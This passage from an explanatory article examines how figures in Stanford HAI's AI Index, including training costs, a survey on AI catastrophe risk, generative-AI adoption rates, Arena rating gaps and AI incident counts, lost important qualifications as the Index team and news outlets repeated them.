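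The same article set DeepSeek's $6 million beside a model called s1 that "cost just $6 to train". DeepSeek's figure, which the article called disputed, is at least the same kind of number as the ones in the chart, but the $6 isn't. Researchers made s1 by giving a finished Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, a little extra training (fine-tuning) on 1,000 examples. The $6 leaves out the millions of dollars' worth of computing that went into the original model.

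### Falling costs in the same series

Two years before the "soaring" headlines, the Index reported nearly the opposite. One takeaway of Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) was that AI had become "more affordable and higher performing", because the cost of training an image classifier had dropped by 63.6% since 2018. The education company DeepLearning.AI also reported falling training costs in *AI Progress Report*, but gave the drop as 63.3%. Popular Science added that such a system cost less than $5 to train in 2021, compared with more than $1,000 in 2017. If those prices belong to the same series as the 63.6% figure, the cost was already below $14 in 2018, and nearly all of the fall since 2017 happened in one year.

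The 2025 AI Index reports a falling price for using AI models just before its section on rising training costs. The price of using a model that scores as well as GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest such model was Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B.

The prices support the 280-fold claim, but the period is wrong. HAI gives it as "approximately 18 months" in the chapter's highlights and 1.5 years in the text, but the two dates are 23 months apart. The error makes the fall look much faster than it was. Prices fell by a factor of about 19 a year over the 23 months, and the same fall over 18 months would be a factor of 43 a year.

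The corrected rate is closer to the findings of later research. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. This cost is also a better measure than HAI's price per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. Models that reason at length before answering can use a great many. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, instead estimate the cost per question, such as 30 cents for OpenAI's o3 to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond.

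Some reported costs rise while others fall because they measure different things. The image classifier and the GPT-3.5-level model are fixed targets, which better chips and methods make cheaper to reach every year. The training cost chart follows the largest models of each year, and developers have used the savings to build bigger ones. According to the 2025 edition, the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, which is roughly a fivefold increase a year, while hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper a year. Compute grows much faster than hardware prices fall, so the total cost still rises sharply.

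### Fewer disclosures

Gemini Ultra still had the highest estimated cost in the 2025 chart, ahead of Llama 3.1 at $170 million and xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million. Training costs may not have peaked, though. Companies were disclosing less, so Epoch could estimate costs for only a few 2024 models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

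None of the fifteen takeaways in the 2026 edition includes a training cost, and the research and development chapter no longer has a section on the subject. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how long they trained several of their largest models. This is probably why the dollar figures are missing, since chip-hours are hard to count without knowing the training time.

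The Index team still publishes estimates of training compute. When Epoch has neither hardware details nor the model's size and training data, it may infer the compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. A developer with better training methods can get the same score from less compute, and the estimate will then be too high.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. He says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The next day, in a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and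 Fable, to have used more.

Epoch's formula gives a rough idea of what 10²⁶ operations would cost. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilization the computation would take about 70 million chip-hours. That comes to $140 million at DeepSeek's $2 an hour, or about $390 million at the $5.50 implied for Llama. Cottier and colleagues had projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Some model may yet cost that much, but Anthropic has evidently trained frontier models with final runs that cost far less.

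## What happens to figures that the Index takes from others?

The AI Index collects many figures from outside sources, including Epoch AI's cost estimates. The introduction to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) describes the team's work as tracking, collating, distilling and visualizing data about AI. Distilling is the risky step, because a one-paragraph takeaway rarely has room for the wording of a survey question or the rules for counting an incident. All four figures in this section reached the public without a detail that changes their meaning. Sometimes a newsroom dropped the detail, and sometimes the Index team had already done so.

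### "Nuclear-level catastrophe"

In April 2023 several news outlets reported that about a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe", and some wrongly attributed the finding to a Stanford survey. The figure comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. A team from three other American universities ran it in May and June 2022.

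Respondents saw 32 disputed statements and could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each. One statement was that it is "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause", within this century, a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly. Respondents weren't asked how likely such a catastrophe was, so someone who put the chance at a few percent could reasonably have agreed.

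The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The 36% who agreed were therefore at most 118 people. Americans made up 58% of the sample but 35% of the field's professional association, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with milder wording than "all-out nuclear war", so Michael and colleagues think that 36% understates serious concern about AI. In the sample, 23% both agreed with the statement and expected NLP research to do more good than harm.

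The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe" comes from a short label that the researchers wrote for their charts, which respondents never saw. In the chapter on public opinion, Stanford HAI used the label in both the chart and the text, writing that "only 36%" of researchers felt AI decisions could cause such a catastrophe. This wording left out "plausible" and "this century". The chapter did name Michael and colleagues under the chart, link to their paper and give the number of respondents. Its highlights, and the Stanford HAI web page that repeats them, cite three other results from the survey rather than this one.

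Reporters picked up the 36% figure anyway. *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), published in *Fortune* on April 10, attributed it in the headline to "a new Stanford report", which is defensible. But the article also referred to "researchers surveyed by Stanford" and "the Stanford researchers surveyed", as if the respondents worked there. Futurism wrote that Stanford had conducted the survey, though it usefully explained that the figure concerned an AI's own decisions, not human misuse. The Jerusalem Post also called it Stanford's survey and said it showed how AI could help nuclear science, evidently confusing the survey with another part of the Index.

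IT-Online, working from material supplied by the company Atlas VPN, made the largest change. It reported that over a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI *will* cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. But it was more careful than most about the source, describing the poll of NLP researchers and giving the correct dates.

The survey closed five months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but Bove reported the 36% alongside ChatGPT and the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A reader would naturally take the figure as researchers' reaction to those events.

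Fox News had one of the more alarming headlines but the best account of the survey. In *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, Koberg (2023) credited researchers at three universities, printed the full statement and noted that more people had disagreed with it than agreed. The only misquotation that affects the statement's meaning was "possible" instead of "plausible".

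Another result from the same survey changed slightly each time it was reported. In the survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the Index, this became a statement that recent progress "was leading the AI community toward" AGI. Bove wrote that research was "moving on from generative A.I." to creating AGI, and by May, Fortune (2023) described research as "quickly moving towards AGI", although the survey had not asked about speed.

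The researchers therefore dropped "plausible" first, in their own label, which the Index team copied. Press reports left out the survey's authors and date, though the Index gave both. Felton (2022), in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, had already used the broader term "AI researchers" on the website IFLScience seven months earlier.

### "53% population adoption"

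According to the eighth takeaway of the 2026 edition, it took generative AI no more than three years to reach 53% "population adoption", and both the personal computer and the internet spread more slowly. The same paragraph gives figures of 61% for Singapore, 64% for the United Arab Emirates and 28.3% for the United States, which ranks 24th. The 53% figure can't be the world average if a country at 28.3% ranks 24th in the world.

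The 53% is an American figure. The chart behind it, in the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), comes from the Project on Workforce at Harvard. According to a footnote, the sample was people aged 18 to 64. The footnote gives only the surveys' initials, RPS and CPS, and no country. These stand for the Real-Time Population Survey and the Current Population Survey, which both cover the United States.

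The takeaway therefore gives two adoption rates for the United States, 53% and 28.3%, without telling readers that both describe the same country. They differ because the Harvard project asks people whether they use generative AI, while the 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate from telemetry, the usage data that its software sends back. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company adjusts this data for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period. Stanford HAI mistakenly calls these country figures "survey-based".

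The survey measures use in the United States more directly, although people may misremember or interpret "use" generously. Microsoft has to infer what happens on devices it can't observe, but it applies the same method in every country, which a ranking requires.

Microsoft also estimates the share of the world's working-age population that uses generative AI. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reported in May that this share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The marketing education company SmarterX, however, wrote that generative AI had reached "53% global population adoption", about three times Microsoft's estimate. SmarterX added the word "global", but the takeaway made that reading easy by omitting the country and then saying that the pace "varies by country", as though 53% were the average.

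In HAI's summary article, Lynch probably copied the wrong figure for the United Arab Emirates from the economy chapter. Microsoft had reported 64.0% for the end of 2025. The chapter has 64% in a chart but 54% in its text and highlights.

The claim about speed is better supported. The chart measures adoption of computers from the IBM PC in 1981 and of the internet from 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic. People were using both before then, so earlier starting dates would make their adoption look even slower. But the comparison favors generative AI in one respect, because an American in 1981 had to buy a machine, while ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a phone or a computer.

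### A gap of 2.7%

The second takeaway in the 2026 Index is headed "The U.S.-China AI model performance gap has effectively closed." The evidence is that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March. The takeaway doesn't specify what the 2.7% is a percentage of.

The figure comes from the Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the technical chapter, Stanford HAI gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,503 and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview 1,464. The difference is 39 points, which the team divided by the lower rating:

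39 ÷ 1,464 = 2.7%

This percentage has almost no meaning because Arena ratings, unlike weights or prices, have no natural zero. A rating of zero doesn't mean that a model has no ability. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the order of the models and the predicted result of every match would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 39 ÷ 2,464, or 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the percentage gap would grow to 8.4%.

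Only the difference between two ratings carries information. The Elo formula, which the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, converts a difference of *d* points into the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With a 39-point lead, people should prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time and Dola-Seed's about 44%, if a tie counts as half a vote for each. The advantage is real but small, and "nearly even" would be a fair description.

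The team described two gaps in opposite ways, although the ratings behind them look much alike. In one highlight of the chapter, it wrote that the US–China gap has "effectively closed". In the highlight just above, it wrote that the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, has "reopened".

| Comparison | Date | Gap in points | HAI's percentage | Leader's expected share of votes |
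|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed over open | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| US over China | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US over China | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The open-weight gap and the gap between the United States and China both nearly vanished, then grew to seven or eight times their smallest size. With the gaps at 49 and 39 points respectively, it is hard to see why the first should count as reopened and the second as closed.

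The chapter gives several warnings about the Arena. Voters may prefer an answer for its length, style or position on the screen, and the answer they prefer isn't always correct. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that companies can test several versions of a model privately. They also found that training on Arena-style conversations can improve results on tests derived from the Arena. So a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Many models also have overlapping uncertainty ranges, and the top 15 span only about 46 points.

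If two models both answer an everyday question well, Arena voters have little reason to prefer one, even when it is much better at difficult work. The ratings are therefore evidence of what users preferred in March 2026, but they can't show that American and Chinese models were equally capable.

The takeaway includes none of these warnings and doesn't mention the Arena, votes or points. SmarterX repeated "effectively closed" and the 2.7% almost word for word. Most of the distortion in this case happened before the press coverage, when the Index team turned a chess-style rating into a percentage and based its conclusion on that percentage.

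### More incidents or more reports?

The sixth takeaway of the 2026 edition is that documented AI incidents rose 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362. The previous edition took the figure of 233 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. Editors then decide whether it describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and group articles about the same event into one incident.

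An event enters the count only if somebody notices it, somebody writes about it, somebody submits the article and an editor accepts it. The total therefore depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harmful events per unit of use × share of events recorded

If AI use rose by 25% and the share of events that people recorded rose by 24%, the count would go up by 55% even though AI was no more dangerous per use. These percentages are only an illustration, because the takeaway gives no data on either. More use at the same rate of harm means that more people get hurt, while better reporting only reveals harm that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

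The count is almost certainly too low to measure all harm, since many events never reach a newspaper. It also counts every incident equally, so a fake video that fooled few people and a fatal accident each add one. Readers can't tell from a rise of 129 incidents whether the typical incident has become more or less serious.

An earlier edition explained this better. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) used a different source, the AIAAIC repository, which collects controversies as well as incidents. That edition reported that the number of incidents and controversies had grown 26-fold since 2012, and attributed the growth to "both greater use of AI technologies and awareness of misuse possibilities". Futurism quoted this explanation in full in the same article that credited Stanford with the NLP survey. The 26-fold rise and the 55% rise shouldn't be combined into one trend, because the two databases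 have different rules about what to include.

The 2026 takeaway has no such explanation. Its text keeps the accurate word "documented", but Stanford HAI itself left that qualification out of the heading, which has "incidents rising sharply" and is the part people are most likely to copy.

### Who gets the credit?

In the Index's defense, few policymakers or reporters would otherwise come across a survey of language researchers, a Harvard chart and an estimate from Microsoft's telemetry, let alone all in one place. The team prints a source under each chart, often links to the original paper, and thanks its data suppliers by name in the 2026 front matter. Koberg's article is evidence that such credits can lead reporters to the original research, because its details about the survey appear in Michael and colleagues' paper but not in the Index chapter.

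The Index credits its outside sources in parts of the report that people seldom copy. The takeaways on adoption, the US–China gap and incidents don't name Harvard, Microsoft, the Arena or the incident database. The citation that Stanford HAI recommends lists 23 people from the Index's staff and steering committee, followed by Stanford University, so a reporter who uses it for Microsoft's numbers will credit them to Stanford.

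The omission matters more when the supplier has an interest in the result. HAI presents the Index as neutral, but its ranking of countries by AI use comes from Microsoft, which sells AI products. Readers of the takeaway can't tell that the estimates are Microsoft's. Microsoft's interest isn't evidence that its estimates are wrong, and the company itself cautions that no single metric is perfect. Adding the three words "by Microsoft's estimate" would have identified the source, and adding "of Americans aged 18 to 64" would have made SmarterX's mistake much less likely.
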